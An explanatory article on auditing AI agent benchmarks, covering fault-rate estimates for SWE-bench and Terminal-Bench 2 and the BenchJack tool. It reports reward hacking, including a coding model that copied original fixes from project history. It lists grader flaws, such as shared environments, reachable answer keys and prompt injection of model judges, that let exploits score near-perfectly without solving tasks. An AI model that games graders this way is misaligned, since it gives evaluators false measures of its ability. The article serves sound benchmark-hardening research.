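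The overlap between two separately made lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults are missing from both. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 listed 21 issues. The tool found 14 of these and, if the reviewers were right, at least eight other real ones. If the maintainers caught the same share of all faults as they did of the tool's 22, about 64%, the benchmark had about 33 faults. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the lists are independent, and obvious faults tend to appear on both.

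OpenAI's reviewers judged 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified faulty. The static version of Auto Benchmark Audit gave 21 of the 500 a major rating and 36 a minor one, so it missed at least 25 of OpenAI's 82 even if every task it flagged was among them. It did flag the pylint task with the unnamed function. On SWE-bench Pro, it rated 11.6% of tasks major and 19.4% minor. The combined 31% is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but the two audits may have flagged different tasks. For coding benchmarks at least, the static audit's major rating seems to be a stricter standard than OpenAI's.

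### What false alarms do to the 25.7%

The share of tasks with a real major issue depends on the tool's errors in both directions:

real share = flagged share × precision / recall

The table applies this to the 25.7% for three levels of precision. The last column assumes the tool finds two-thirds of the real faults, about the same share as it found on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Precision | Real share if the tool misses nothing | Real share if it misses a third |
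|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.9% | 19.3% |
| 73% (strict human review) | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| 91% (looser human review) | 23.4% | 35.1% |

False alarms and missed faults partly cancel, so 25.7% could be about right even though many of the flags are wrong. The range in the table is wide, but it still understates the uncertainty, because the sample had only 56 findings and the strict precision could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The reviewers also checked findings, while the 25.7% counts tasks. A flagged task has 1.6 major findings on average, and only one has to be real for the flag to be correct, so precision for tasks may be somewhat higher.

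A bigger problem is that the 12 benchmarks people reviewed include none from the safety or medical groups, which have the two highest rates in the study. The reviewed benchmarks cover coding, computer use, mathematics, images and professional work. If half of the flagged safety tasks were false alarms, the 42.2% rate for that group would fall to 21.1% before any allowance for missed faults. It would therefore be a mistake to cite 42.2% as the share of safety tasks that are broken.

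### Why scores rise when flagged tasks are dropped

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks and recalculated published scores. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. One would expect this increase whether the flagged tasks had unfair tests that rejected correct work or were fair but hard.

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and an auditor flags 100 tasks, of which the agent passes 44. Removing the flagged tasks raises the agent's score from 80% to 89% (356/400). The score rises by the same amount whether the agent's 56 failures on those tasks came from broken tests or difficult problems.

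The detailed results give some support to both explanations. For the top agent on SWE-bench Verified, dropping the tasks with major issues raised the score from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also dropping those with minor issues raised it to 90.8%. More than half of the rise came from the tasks with minor issues, which the tool defines as ones a competent developer could solve with deliberate work. These tasks may be partly unfair, because some developers would choose another reasonable reading and fail, but they are also likely to be harder than average.

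The researchers tested a related worry, that the trajectory audit flags a task merely because an agent failed it. The audit also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, which is evidence against the worry in its simplest form. But the audit could still be biased towards flagging hard tasks, since agents pass some of those too.

Repairing the tasks would be a better test than removing them. Once researchers add the grader's requirements to a task's instruction, agents should do much better if the task was unfair, but little better if it was only hard. Researchers could also run the five-developer test with real developers on a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks.

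Changes in rank are easy to overrate too. Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified left the top three agents in place and moved some in the middle by up to eight places, but those middle agents had started within about two points of each other. Yao and colleagues, who built TestJack, also point out that removing flawed tasks can correct unfair failures but leaves false passes in place.

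### BenchJack

BenchJack runs the exploits it finds, which avoids much of the dispute over accuracy. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. In one case, a coding model got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying the original fixes from the project's history.

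The last column shows in how many of the ten benchmarks each class of flaw directly allowed a high score. Some benchmarks count in two classes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs input that the agent controls | 2 |
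| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can instruct a model judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that only resembles an answer | 1 |
| Gaps in grading logic | A path through the grader gives credit without checking the work | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

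BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the agent's output enters the grader, then searches for each class of flaw. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation, and it must not solve any tasks. If the harness still reports a high score, it has a flaw, regardless of whether the auditing model's reasoning was sound.

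Wang, Li and colleagues got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks this way. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, the exploit worked fully on only one group of tasks. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, most of which affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score, so the number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is.

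The runs prove that each benchmark had at least one usable flaw. They don't prove each of the 219 flaws individually, because many can't raise a score by themselves. They also don't show that published scores are inflated. An agent could have used these flaws, but only its trajectories can show whether it did.

The researchers next had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Patches worked best where the original design kept the agent and the grader well separated. Where the two ran in the same process, BenchJack could usually get around the patch, and the benchmark needed a new design.

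For four of the better-designed benchmarks, the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times. The exploitable share fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in all four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found nothing more, but Claude Code both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so a different model or a skilled person might still find a way in. A benchmark's owner should also rerun the reference solutions after each patch, because a grader that rejects everything would also have an exploitable share of zero.

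### What human review still has to decide

Checking a language model's findings can easily cost more than producing them. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly $20,000 for all 34,285 tasks. It reported 14,024 major issues, which would take a person more than 2,300 hours to check at ten minutes each.

Some of the decisions need expertise in the task's subject. In one BIXBench task, the agent has to find which genes are more or less active in patients than in a control group, and the reference solution adjusts for sex although the instruction doesn't mention it. A language model can point out the difference, but a biologist has to decide whether any competent analyst would make that adjustment without being told, in which case the task is fair. The person who wrote the reference solution that drops two samples may also have had a sound scientific reason, but the agent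 can't know it.

Reviewers can also reject a finding. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style tasks, the auditor objected that the answer key accepted only a link to a personal copy of some software, although the instruction called for official sources, and the human reviewer disagreed. The published account doesn't include the reviewer's reasons, which makes it hard to learn from the disagreement. An audit report should therefore record the reason for each rejection.

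The drug-list task asks for SMILES notation, but its grader expects drug names. Changing the grader to read SMILES or the instruction to ask for drug names would remove the contradiction, but only the first change would still test whether the agent can write SMILES. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every such change.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that a developer could selectively drop flagged tasks to raise its own score. The benchmark's owner can prevent this by committing to an exclusion rule before anyone calculates its effect on particular models.

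Reviewers should also read a sample of the unflagged tasks to estimate how many faulty ones the tool missed. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 500 tasks and reviewers confirm that 73 are faulty. They then read a random 80 of the 400 unflagged tasks and find faults in eight. That suggests about 40 of the 400 are faulty, which brings the total to 113, or 22.6% of the benchmark, and puts the tool's recall at 73/113, or 65%. With a sample of 80, the number of missed tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 75, so a team that needs a more precise estimate has to read more unflagged tasks.
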